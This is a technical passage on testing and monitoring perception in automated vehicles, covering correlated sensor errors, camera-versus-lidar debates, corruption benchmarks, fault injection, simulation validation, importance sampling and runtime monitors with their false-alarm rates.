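A developer who relies on a low correlation has to show that it is low. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data this takes for two networks, either of which can trigger a detection. If p is the permitted probability of both failing at once, each network may fail with a probability of about √p, as long as the correlation is no larger than roughly √p too. An estimate of a correlation from N trials has a standard error of about 1/√N. To show that the correlation is below √p, even if it is really zero, the developer needs

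z / √N ≤ √p, and therefore N ≥ z² / p

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 95% confidence, so z² is 2.7. This is nearly the same as the 3/p trials of the direct test.

Counting failures gives the same result. In the two-out-of-three example, the second sensor may fail during at most one in 4.6 million failures of the first. By the zero-failure rule, the developer has to observe 14 million failures of the first sensor without the second failing during any of them. At one failure every 650 hours, that takes 9 billion hours. If the developer checks all three pairs during the same drive, 3 billion hours are enough, the same number the rule gives for testing the complete system.

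Even a weaker claim needs a lot of data. In Gottschalk and colleagues' best case, using two independent networks reduces the number of frames needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million. If the correlation between the networks is 0.01, the number falls only to 37 billion, and the developer still has to prove that the correlation is that low.

A developer can speed up the search by provoking failures. For example, a test team could create fog on a track until the lidar has missed a dummy 300 times. If the radar detects the dummy every time, the radar's chance of missing it when the lidar does is below 1% with 95% confidence. This result holds only for that fog, dummy and track, and it is enough to support a correlation of 0.01 but not one as low as 0.0000002. The test also doesn't cover causes the team didn't think of, such as a software fault that delays both sensors' data.

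### Measured correlations

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often neural networks make the same mistakes. They trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset and tiny photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR10 dataset. They varied whether the two networks shared training images, architecture and the method for setting initial weights.

| | Letters | Photographs |
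|---|---|---|
| Correlation, same training images | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Correlation, different training images | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Average accuracy, same training images | 91% | 72% |
| Average accuracy, different training images | 90% | 66% |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference to the correlation between the two networks' errors. Using different training images lowered the correlation but also the accuracy. If each network has an error rate of 10% and the correlation is 0.57, both are wrong on about 6% of the images, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

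The group also sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were. Among the most uncertain eighth, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45. Among the most confident eighth, it was close to 1, so when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. Some of these images may have had wrong labels. But if the pattern also occurs in driving, comparing two confident networks would reveal few of their errors.

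Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but in the preliminary experiments it made the networks less accurate. Showing the networks three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a substitute for different sensors, lowered the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to bring the test effort close to that for independent systems. The experiments used small images and simple networks with error rates of around 10% or more, so the figures do not carry over to a car's sensors, but they do show that developers cannot take independence for granted.

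Berk and colleagues expected only weak dependence between radar, camera and lidar, because the sensors measure different physical quantities, but called for research to measure it. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide data for camera and lidar. They ran a camera detector (StreamPETR) and a lidar detector (TransFusion-L) separately on the same nuScenes scenes, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The study doesn't calculate a correlation, but its published shares are enough to do so:

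| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The correlation is well above zero at every distance. It is higher for all objects together than for nearby ones, partly because distance makes detection harder for both sensors, as fog did in the earlier example. The correlation is 0.31 for pedestrians and 0.49 for cars.

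Two features of the study limit how far a safety argument can rely on these figures. The miss rates again count errors at single moments, not errors that last for a whole window. A detection also counted only if its box and the labelled box, seen from above, shared at least 30% of their combined area, so a sideways error of 0.4 metres was enough to make a pedestrian's 0.7-metre-wide box a miss. The correlation between lasting, dangerous misses could therefore be much lower.

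It could also be higher, because nuScenes has no labels for objects without lidar or radar points, and both detectors would probably have missed some of these. Cao and colleagues did not examine radar, ghosts, or the effects of weather or light. With other detectors, they found that better ones missed fewer objects together, but that some patterns remained, such as cameras being relatively better at finding pedestrians than at finding cars.

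If the correlation of 0.16 for nearby objects applied to the lasting errors of three sensors, the two-out-of-three rule would allow each sensor 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ errors per hour. That is only about two and a half times the rate allowed for the complete system, so testing the sensors separately would save very little testing.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Waymo equips its taxis with cameras, radar and lidar, while Tesla relies on cameras. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo contro Tesla* reports on a talk about Waymo's driverless operations by Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice-president for onboard software. He called cameras extraordinary but insufficient on their own, and argued that radar and lidar cover their blind spots.

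Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, replies that experts have always claimed that safe automated driving needs lidar, radar and detailed maps, but that Tesla is proving them wrong. He argues that cameras alone can make automated driving safe, comfortable and affordable. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in a post on X in August 2025 that radar and lidar even reduce safety, because the software cannot determine which sensor is right when their readings conflict with those from the cameras.

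The problem Musk raised is real, especially with two sensors. Suppose each misses 1% of objects and reports a ghost in 1% of empty areas, independently of the other. If the car accepts an object that either sensor reports, it misses only 0.01% of objects, but the ghost rate doubles to about 2%. If it requires both sensors to agree, the two rates swap. With a third independent sensor, a two-out-of-three vote reduces both to about 0.03%. An extra sensor can also make trained fusion worse, as Park and colleagues' tests with a blocked camera showed.

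However, removing a sensor does not remove the error that caused the disagreement. If a camera misses a pedestrian whom the lidar detects, a car without lidar has no conflict to resolve, but it also doesn't detect the pedestrian. Within 10 metres, the lidar detector in Cao and colleagues' study found 72% of the objects that the camera detector missed, and the camera detector found 67% of those that the lidar detector missed. This supports Waymo's claim that different sensors compensate for each other's limitations. It does not show whether a car with both is safer overall, because the study did not count detections of objects that weren't there. The study also used StreamPETR as its camera detector rather than Tesla's software, which may miss far fewer objects.

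The correlations also weaken the claim that three different types of sensor with modest error rates are almost perfect together. In Cao and colleagues' data, camera and lidar together missed nearly twice as many nearby objects as they would have if their errors were independent. Even if adding lidar is a good way to reduce errors, it may therefore not be a good way to reduce the amount of testing needed.

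A camera-only developer has even less to gain from the voting argument. Low sun, darkness and fog affect all the cameras at once, as well as all the networks that process their images, and Gottschalk and colleagues' classifiers failed together more often than not even after training on different images. The developer would have to show directly that the complete system fails rarely enough. Tesla has an advantage because its customers' cars can cover in days a distance that a test fleet would need years to drive. But a supervising driver may prevent the crashes that the zero-failure rule is meant to count. Supervised miles therefore cannot count as failure-free trials without a separate estimate of what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

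## Testing with corrupted data, injected faults and simulation

Road tests rarely include dense fog, a misaligned lidar or a pedestrian who disappears from the object list at a critical moment, so developers create such cases artificially. They can alter recorded sensor data, alter the perception output before it reaches the planner, or simulate the whole driving scene.

| Where the tester intervenes | Example in the van scene | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
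|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sensor data | Add fog to the camera and lidar data | Does perception still find the pedestrian? | Whether the car would have stopped, because a recording does not react to braking |
| Perception output | Delete the pedestrian from the object list for half a second | Does this error cause a crash? | How often perception makes this error |
| Simulated world | Simulate the street, the sensors and the traffic | Does the complete car stop in time? | Whether real sensors and people behave like the simulated ones |

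Testers can also combine these methods, for example by corrupting the sensor data inside a simulated world.

### Corrupting recorded data

A corruption benchmark takes a labelled dataset, damages the sensor data in a controlled way and scores detectors against the original labels. In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied 16 kinds of corruption to nuScenes, most of them at three strengths. They simulated fog with visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 metres, using matching settings for camera and lidar, and snowfall of 5, 35 and 70 millimetres per hour. To simulate misalignment, they rotated the sensors relative to each other by one to three degrees in part of the data. To simulate missing sensor data, they deleted up to five of the six camera images or up to 20 of the lidar's 32 beams.

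The group measured robustness as the share of its clean score that a detector keeps:

resilience = average score on corrupted data / score on clean data

All six detectors in the test fused camera and lidar data. Is-Fusion had the highest nuScenes detection score on clean data (74.0) but kept only 62% of it on average. CMT scored 72.9 on clean data and kept 67%, while BEVFusion scored 71.4 and kept 55%. The detector with the highest clean score was therefore not the most robust.

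Losing only the camera images or only part of the lidar echoes had little effect, but losing both at once did far more damage. A test that corrupts one sensor at a time can miss this. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) corrupts either the camera images or the lidar points while the other sensor stays clean. This helps to locate a weakness, but real fog affects both sensors. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) adds a test in which heavy fog, snow and motion blur affect both sensors together.

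Mean average precision scores from recent papers also allow a rough comparison between fused and single-sensor detection. The scores below on clean data come from *SARFusion*, those with a missing sensor from *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), and those in synthetic snow from *MambaFusion* (2026).

| | Camera only | Lidar only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, separate detectors | 34–37 | 53–65 | 65–71 |
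| Fused networks, best result with the sensors that remain | 35 | 64 | 67 |
| Synthetic snow, separate detectors | 5–6 | 28–56 | 53–67 |

A fused network's score drops by about 3 points when it loses its cameras and by about half when it loses its lidar. In snow, the weakest fused detector scored 52.7 and the better lidar-only detector 55.9, so adding a camera does not guarantee a better result, although these detectors also differ in other ways. The camera scores were very low, possibly because heavy snow hides most objects from a camera or because the artificial flakes cause errors in a network that has never processed anything like them.

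Results also depend heavily on the benchmark. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports that its detector kept 94% of its nuScenes detection score on nuScenes-C, another set of corruptions, while the six detectors in *MSC-Bench* kept 55% to 67%. The better detector may explain part of this gap, but the benchmarks also contain different corruptions at different strengths. These averages do not account for how often each corruption occurs on the road, so they do not estimate risk.

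### Whether synthetic fog predicts real fog

The names of fog levels are not comparable across papers. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) adds fog to images from the Waymo dataset and calls a density of β = 0.03 per metre "light" and 0.12 per metre "very heavy". Visibility is about 3/β, so these densities correspond to about 100 and 25 metres. The paper's "moderate" fog, with a visibility of about 50 metres, is as dense as the most severe fog in *MSC-Bench*.

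Synthetic fog is useful for training. The same study reports about 15% better recall than its baseline, and Panwar and colleagues found that training on several fog densities works better than training on one. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained on mixed densities needed only 75% of the data to match detectors trained on a single density. That study trains the detector on synthetic fog first and then adapts it to real fog, a step that would be unnecessary if synthetic fog were a perfect substitute.

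Synthetic fog needs to be more realistic for validation than for training, because a network can learn something useful from unrealistic fog, but a miss rate measured in it may be wrong. The usual formula may not be realistic enough, since it assumes the same density everywhere and leaves out water on the sensor covers. The fog in Ikeda and colleagues' car park formed patches whose echoes displaced those of the vehicles.

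To check synthetic fog directly, a team could record the same parked cars and dummies in clear air and in real fog of measured density. They would then add synthetic fog of that density to the clear recording and compare which objects the detector misses in the real and synthetic fog. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes this kind of comparison for simulated rain. It argues that the stated rainfall rate is not enough, and that testers must also check whether simulated rain degrades perception as real rain does.

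Without such a check, tests in synthetic fog are better evidence for ranking detectors than for estimating their miss rates. If every detector misses twice as many pedestrians in real fog as in synthetic fog, the ranking is still correct, but each estimated miss rate is half the true rate. None of the fog studies above establishes even that detectors rank the same in real fog as in synthetic fog.

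### Injecting sensor faults into a driving system

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) examined whether sensor faults lead to crashes, which detection scores do not show. They tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo processes camera and lidar data with separate networks and then fuses the results. They modelled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults, injected each into 100 simulated scenarios, and repeated the experiment ten times.

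Each scenario ran once without the fault and then with many versions of it. A result counted as a safety violation only if the car had driven correctly in the fault-free run. Violations included collisions, blocking other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. A genetic algorithm searched for fault settings that caused violations by keeping the most harmful versions of a fault and varying them further.

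| Fault | Average violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Lidar rotated | 95 |
| Lidar shifted | 91 |
| Rain, snow or mud on the lidar | 86 |
| Lidar beams lost through ageing | 61 |
| Cracked camera lens | 34 |
| Overexposed camera | 28 |
| Raindrops on the camera lens | 10 |
| Camera rotated | 0.6 |
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |

A rotated lidar was far more dangerous than a rotated camera, because Apollo takes the positions of objects mainly from the lidar. Colour errors in the camera image also caused Apollo to misclassify traffic lights. With a red tint, it classified green lights as red and stopped at the junction. With a yellow tint, it classified yellow lights as green and drove through.

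The search looked for harmful settings, so these counts are not failure rates for the road. They also depend on how the tester models the fault. When the group replaced its own fault models with those from an earlier benchmark but kept the same scenarios and search, misalignment caused 53 violations instead of 96, and overexposure caused 10 instead of 28.

The group then recreated some of the failures with a real vehicle running Apollo, using cardboard boxes as road users. It covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a bright torch at both sensors. The violation occurred again in 60% of the cases with a covered lens, about 80% of those with a displaced or rotated lidar, and 92% of those with strong light. This is good evidence that many of the simulated failures are real. But the group repeated only cases that had failed in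 simulation, so the experiment does not show how many real failures the simulation would miss.

Fusion can also cause a crash when one sensor is right. *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 150 such failures in simulations of openpilot, a driver assistance system with a camera and radar. In one, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead, and the radar measured 3.9 metres. Except at very low speed, openpilot's standard rule accepted a vehicle ahead only if the camera software was more than 50% confident. The camera software's confidence was too low, so openpilot discarded the radar measurement and the car accelerated into the cyclist.

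To confirm that fusion had caused the crashes, the group repeated each one with a rule that always chose the sensor whose reading was closest to the true distance. If the crash no longer happened, the original rule had caused it. This test works only in simulation, where the true distance is available at every moment.

### Injecting false perceptions

A tester can bypass the sensors and change the object list directly. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) did this at a simulated junction without traffic lights, where a car had to find a gap between five others travelling at up to 54 km/h. The study ran 8,695 simulations with ordinary sensor noise and 9,661 with an additional error.

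The added errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision. About one in a hundred ordinary runs ended in a collision, compared with three or four in a hundred runs with added errors.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with ordinary runs |
|---|---|
| A car is missing | 5.2 times |
| A whole sector of the view is missing | 4.9 times |
| All cars appear at the wrong angle | 2.5 times |
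| A ghost car appears | 2.2 times |
| The object list arrives late | 1.8 times |
| All distances are wrong by the same percentage | 1.5 times (may be due to chance) |

The effects again varied widely around the average. A 0.58-second delay tripled the odds, but a 0.29-second delay had no clear effect. Rotating all positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while the same rotation to the left did not raise them, probably because of the direction of the cross traffic. The results therefore apply to this junction and the simplified planner the group used.

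The odds probably understate the danger of an error that occurs. In half of the test conditions, the program decided at the start of each run whether the error would be present throughout, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, about 82% of these runs would be expected to have no error, but the analysis counted those too as runs with an error. The group recommends that future studies report how often the errors were active.

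When the probability of an error was 1%, the average smallest distance to another car was 1.6 metres shorter than in ordinary runs, about the same reduction as at 10% and 25%. Such rare errors should hardly change the average, which suggests that the runs with errors also differed from the ordinary runs in some other way. The distance results are therefore weaker evidence than the collisions, which increased with the probability of an error.

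### Ways to simulate perception

Simulations differ in how they produce the planner's input. A physics-based simulator traces light, laser pulses or radar waves from their source to each surface and back to a virtual sensor. The real perception software then processes the resulting data. A tester can build any scene, including crashes, and knows the exact position of every object. Panwar and colleagues used one such simulator, CARLA, to render about 660 scenes with identical geometry in different densities of fog. The main weakness is that details such as wet clothing, dirty glass and multiple radar reflections are hard to model and slow to compute.

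Neural reconstruction starts from a recorded drive. A program adjusts a neural network, or many small translucent blobs called Gaussians, until the images calculated from them match the recorded ones. The program can then show the street from a slightly different position, or with a pedestrian added or removed. The images can look very realistic near the recorded path, but they get worse as the virtual car moves away from that path, because the cameras never recorded the far sides of objects.

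Generative networks can produce images of streets that don't exist, for example from a sketch of the road and the positions of the vehicles. They offer the most variety but the least control over the scene: a generated pedestrian may stand a metre from the requested position or change shape between frames, which makes the reference truth unreliable.

A perception error model leaves out sensor signals completely. It takes the true list of objects and returns a list with realistic errors:

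perceived objects = true objects + errors

To build a perception error model, a team runs its detector on labelled recordings and measures how often it misses objects, how far off its position estimates are, and how these errors vary with distance, size and occlusion. The simulator then draws errors with the same probabilities. This is much faster than simulating sensors, so a team can run far more tests.

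The model also has to reproduce how long errors last, because independently drawn misses would almost never continue for a full second. Nascimento and colleagues also point out that some models only change objects that really exist, so they cannot produce ghost objects.

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) show in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* that a small number of successful runs proves little. They built an error model from BEVFusion's mistakes on nuScenes and adjusted their driving system until it had no crashes in 100 random samples in each of five scenarios. By the zero-failure rule, this shows only that fewer than about 3% of samples would cause a crash.

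They then searched for errors that caused a crash but still earned a high detection score. In a left turn, one missed detection out of 384, combined with position errors averaging 12 centimetres, was enough to cause a crash. Most of the crash-causing errors they found had higher detection scores than 99% of BEVFusion's results on nuScenes, and the errors were fairly likely according to the error model. But small random changes to the errors usually prevented the crash, so each dangerous combination occupies only a small part of the range of possible errors. The group acknowledges that it cannot calculate the total probability of such combinations.

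### Validating the simulator

A simulator is itself a model, so a team needs evidence that the simulator's results match reality. The most direct method is to record a real test drive, rebuild the same road, vehicles and movements in the simulator, and compare the two on three levels.

The first comparison is between simulated and real sensor signals, such as the number and strength of lidar echoes from a car at 50 metres. Longman and colleagues, for example, compared their simulated radar interference with measurements. But similar signals are not sufficient, because a network may react to small differences that a person would ignore.

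The team therefore also compares detections. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* cites two examples: Virtual KITTI, which compares object tracking in real driving videos and their virtual copies, and RadSimReal, which compares detection with real and synthetic radar data. Equal averages can mislead. A detector that misses 10 of 100 pedestrians in the real drive and 10 of the same 100 in the simulated one has the same recall in both. If it misses only one pedestrian in both drives, the overlap is no larger than chance would produce, and the simulator has not reproduced the causes of the misses.

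Finally, the team compares driving outcomes, such as when the car brakes and how far from the pedestrian it stops. Results vary between real drives, so the team should repeat the real test several times and check whether the simulated result falls within that variation. The team also needs cases in which the real car nearly failed, because even a poor simulator will predict the outcome correctly if the car stops easily in every test.

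Such evidence covers only the conditions the team has repeated. Matching results on a dry road do not validate simulated spray, and a simulator that suits one lidar may be wrong for another. The accuracy a simulator needs also depends on its purpose. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* therefore examines both whether the gap between simulation and reality is measurable and whether it would change the test's conclusion.

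### Importance sampling

Even a perfect simulator wastes most of its time if it reproduces ordinary traffic, because crashes are so rare. A search like the one by Tian and colleagues finds failures quickly but does not give their probability. Importance sampling can do both. The team simulates dangerous cases more often than they occur on the road, then reduces the weight of each crash accordingly:

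risk ≈ (1/N) × Σ (p/q) over all runs with a crash

Here N is the number of runs, p is how often a case occurs on the road, and q is how often it occurs in the simulation.

In a simplified example, a car meets a stopped vehicle in dense fog once in 100,000 journeys. It crashes in 10% of those cases and never otherwise, so the true risk is one crash per million journeys. Simulating ordinary journeys would take 100 million runs to produce about 100 crashes. The team instead simulates 2,000 journeys and puts a stopped vehicle in fog into half of them. This also produces about 100 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is

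100 × 0.00002 / 2,000 = 0.000001

The estimate is again one crash per million journeys, but it took 50,000 times fewer runs. The statistical uncertainty from the simulation is only about 20% either way.

However, the estimate is proportional to p. If stopped vehicles in dense fog occur once in 20,000 journeys, the true risk is five crashes per million, but the team would still calculate one per million with the same narrow margin. More simulation would narrow the margin further without correcting the estimate.

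The frequency of rare cases is also the hardest to measure. If the team based its figure on five encounters in 500,000 recorded journeys, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 1.6 to 11.7 encounters. The risk could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 crashes per million journeys, a much wider range than the simulation alone would give. If the journeys all took place in a region with little fog, even that range would be too low for foggier regions.

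Errors in the perception error model affect the risk estimate in the same way. If the model makes the simulated car miss the stopped vehicle too rarely, so that it crashes in 10% of cases when the real car would crash in 30%, the risk estimate is too low by a factor of three. Sadeghi and colleagues make this point about all estimates based on samples from an error model, and add that nobody can fully trust such a model. If the frequency were also too low by a factor of five, the estimate would be too low by a factor of fifteen.

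A team can account for uncertainty in its estimates by recalculating the risk with the highest plausible frequency and miss rate for each condition. If the risk still meets the target, that conclusion does not depend on the exact values. This does not help with conditions the team never simulates, because the total risk leaves them out, however dangerous they are.

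## Checking the environment model while driving

Even after a long test programme, perception will still make some dangerous errors on the road. Suppose a developer has shown that it makes at most one every 100,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would make one every ten days. Other errors will come from conditions that nobody tested, or from changes after release, such as a lens that clouds with age. Developers therefore add runtime monitors, which are programs that check during driving whether the car can rely on its environment model.

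A monitor has no ground truth to compare the model with. It has to detect errors from indirect signs, such as a sensor that sends no data or two sensors with conflicting readings, and each sign reveals only some kinds of error.

### Sensor health

The simplest monitors check whether each sensor delivers usable data. In *Evaluation of Novel Safety Concepts for Automotive Perception in Real-World Environments*, Stelzer, Strasser and colleagues fitted a research vehicle with a camera, a radar and three time-of-flight cameras, which measure distance with light and stood in for lidars. If a sensor sent no data for a set time, the software marked it as impaired. In one test, the middle time-of-flight camera failed and a walking pedestrian disappeared from the point cloud. The software then widened the field of view of the other two, and the pedestrian reappeared in less detail. In bright sunlight,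 the software used a sensor's measurements only within a limited range.

The group demonstrated these functions but did not measure how often they failed or raised false alarms. A timeout does not detect a frozen image. Sensor checks cannot detect a network's mistakes, so a monitor also has to check the perception output.

### Consistency between sensors

One way to check the output is to compare two object lists. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) describes a monitor that compares a list from a camera with one from a lidar, built as part of a safety architecture called a dependability cage. The monitor uses the car's speed, steering angle and size to calculate a region of interest around the car, and ignores objects outside it. It then compares the class, distance, width and height of the remaining objects. Because the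 sensors deliver data at different rates, the monitor raises an alarm only when an unmatched object has reached an age limit.

The group tested the monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three indoor scenes. When only the lidar detected a wooden dummy, the monitor raised an alarm if the dummy stood inside the region of interest, but not if it stood outside. When both sensors detected a traffic light inside the region, the monitor raised no alarm. All three results were correct, but three static scenes are not enough to estimate an error rate.

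The monitor also raises no alarm when both sensors miss a pedestrian, because two empty lists count as consistent. Its value therefore depends on how strongly the two channels' errors are correlated. Both channels used the same type of network, YOLO Nano. The group also calculated distances from the lidar's points because the networks did not provide them, so comparing distances may not have been an independent check.

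In the follow-up paper *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. They placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar network detected no vehicle. When the box entered the region of interest, the monitor triggered an emergency stop. The full design calls for a majority vote among several networks, but this test used only two.

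### Physical plausibility over time

A monitor can also check whether an object moves in a physically possible way. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, Intel Labs, 2021) describes an early design that combines this check with a simple lidar check that could run on a small processor suitable for safety functions.

The lidar check enters the raw points in an occupancy grid. An occupied cell that no listed object covers suggests a false negative, and a listed object without any occupied cells suggests a ghost. The motion check compares successive entries for the same object and raises an alarm if its acceleration exceeds 7 metres per second squared or if its next position does not fit its stated speed. To allow for measurement noise, the smallest sudden speed error that the acceleration limit reveals is about

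Δv = a·Δt + √2·σ

where a is the limit, Δt the time between measurements, and σ the uncertainty of the measured speed. With Δt = 0.1 seconds and σ = 1 metre per second, Δv is 0.7 + 1.4 = 2.1 metres per second.

A constant speed error is harder to detect because it produces no false acceleration. If the modelled speed is 3 metres per second too high, the predicted position is wrong by only 0.3 metres after a tenth of a second, which measurement noise can hide. In simulation, the monitor reliably detected constant errors only above 6 metres per second, although the group regarded errors of 3 metres per second as potentially critical. It would not have detected the earlier error of 1 metre per second in a pedestrian's speed.

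When errors made an object appear too far away, the lidar check detected over 90% of those of 0.7 metres with half-metre grid cells, and of 0.4 metres with smaller cells. Such errors are usually more dangerous than those that make an object appear too close. The group produced the errors by altering correct object lists, so the results show what size of error the check can detect, but not what share of a real detector's errors it would catch.

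### Unfamiliar input

Some monitors check whether input differs from the training data, a task known as out-of-distribution detection. A common method stores the features a network calculated for its training images and measures the distance from a new image's features to the nearest stored ones. Another method trains a network to reconstruct the training images and flags a new image if the network reconstructs it poorly.

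Aslam's group also tested a monitor of this kind in the car park. When a person lay on the ground in the car's path, the monitor flagged an unfamiliar scene and the car made an emergency stop. After the group retrained the perception network on the recording, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The test demonstrates a way to learn from unusual cases, but it does not show that the retrained network would recognise someone lying in another position or wearing different clothes.

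Unfamiliar input is an unreliable sign of danger. A newly designed bus shelter may look unlike anything in the training data without affecting pedestrian detection, while a network may miss a half-hidden pedestrian in an ordinary street. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that evaluators should judge monitors by how well they detect actual perception errors.

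### Confidence and calibration

Detectors already attach a confidence to each object, and a monitor could raise an alarm when it is low. This works only if the confidence is calibrated: of all objects reported at 90% confidence, 90% should exist. To measure calibration, an evaluator sorts the detections into groups of similar confidence and calculates

calibration error = Σ w × |average confidence − share that exist|

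where w is each group's share of all detections. Suppose a detector reports 800 objects at 90% confidence, of which 720 exist, and 200 at 60%, of which 80 exist. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Developers often correct the confidence after training. In temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw score s by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s/T))

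A raw score of 4.4 gives a confidence of 99% without the correction and 90% with T = 2. If 90% of the objects detected with this score in the data used to choose T are real, the corrected confidence is right for those data. But if snowflakes start to produce the same score, so that only 60% of such objects are real, the formula still gives 90%, because it applies the same correction to every input.

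In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) address this by making T depend on how closely an object's features resemble those of correctly detected objects in the training data. They report better calibration than with standard methods for both a camera detector and a lidar detector, in familiar and altered conditions.

Bad weather worsens calibration in some detectors but not others. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that the calibration error of the Faster R-CNN detector rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, while several YOLO detectors kept a low error throughout. Developers therefore have to test each detector's calibration in each condition. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that recalibration is difficult without labelled data from the new conditions.

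Calibration affects which objects enter the environment model. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, propose choosing a number λ, the false alarms a developer would accept to avoid one missed object. If a possible object exists with probability p, dropping it has an expected cost of λp and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Keeping it is therefore better when

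p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 99, the software should keep anything that is at least 1% likely to exist. If the detector gives half-hidden pedestrians in fog a confidence of 0.5%, but 5% of these detections are real, the rule wrongly removes them.

The group also set a camera detector's threshold to miss at most 20% of objects on clear days. With the same threshold, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold enough to bring the miss rate back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false detections per image.

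### Monitors trained to predict misses

Calibration does not help with objects the detector misses, because they have no confidence value. Some recent monitors therefore learn from labelled examples to predict when a detector has missed an object.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare the internal features of a camera detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. Their monitor rejects an image if the two sets of features do not fit together. They tested it on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, with the threshold set so that the monitor wrongly rejected 5% of safe images. The detector found 64.3% of people across all images and 84.5% in the images the monitor accepted. At the same setting, it found only about 65% in the images accepted by three methods that look for unfamiliar input, which supports Ferreira and colleagues'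 argument.

Part of the gain may come from rejecting crowded images, since a detector is more likely to miss someone when many people are present. In the images with rain, snow or fog that the monitor accepted, the detector still missed 29% of people. The photographs were not driving data, so these rates do not apply to a car.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) present a monitor that summarises the values inside a lidar detector over four successive frames and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. They tested it on 6,019 frames of driving data from nuScenes, 918 of which contained such a miss.

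Given a random frame with a miss and a random frame without one, the monitor scores the frame with the miss higher 70.4% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a similar monitor that used only one frame achieved 68.6%. The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, at 43.6%, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore more high confidence scores.

To catch 95% of the frames with misses, the monitor had to raise an alarm in 75.9% of the frames without misses. It raised about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, so only 18% of its alarms were correct, barely more than the 15% of frames that contained a miss. When it caught only half of the frames with misses, it still raised a false alarm in 24% of the frames without them. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation but can't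 work alone as a safety mechanism.

### The alarm problem

A monitor needs a far lower false-alarm rate than these because it checks so often. At ten checks per second, or 36,000 an hour, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per check still produces 3.6 false alarms an hour. Buerkle and colleagues called a rate below 0.5% negligible for their motion check, but at this frequency a rate of 0.5% would produce 180 false alarms an hour.

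One remedy is to react only after several alarms in a row. The table shows how many checks per hour would still trigger a false reaction, and how much further the car travels at 50 km/h while waiting for the additional alarms.

| Alarms required in a row | False reactions per hour if alarms are independent | If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another | Delay | Extra distance |
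|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | None | None |
| 2 | 0.00036 | 1.8 | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| 3 | 0.000000036 | 0.9 | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| 5 | Practically none | 0.2 | 0.4 s | 5.6 m |

Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false reactions to one every 2,800 hours if false alarms are independent of each other. But false alarms, like missed detections, often persist from one check to the next, and requiring a second alarm then helps much less. A developer has to measure how long false alarms last before relying on this method.

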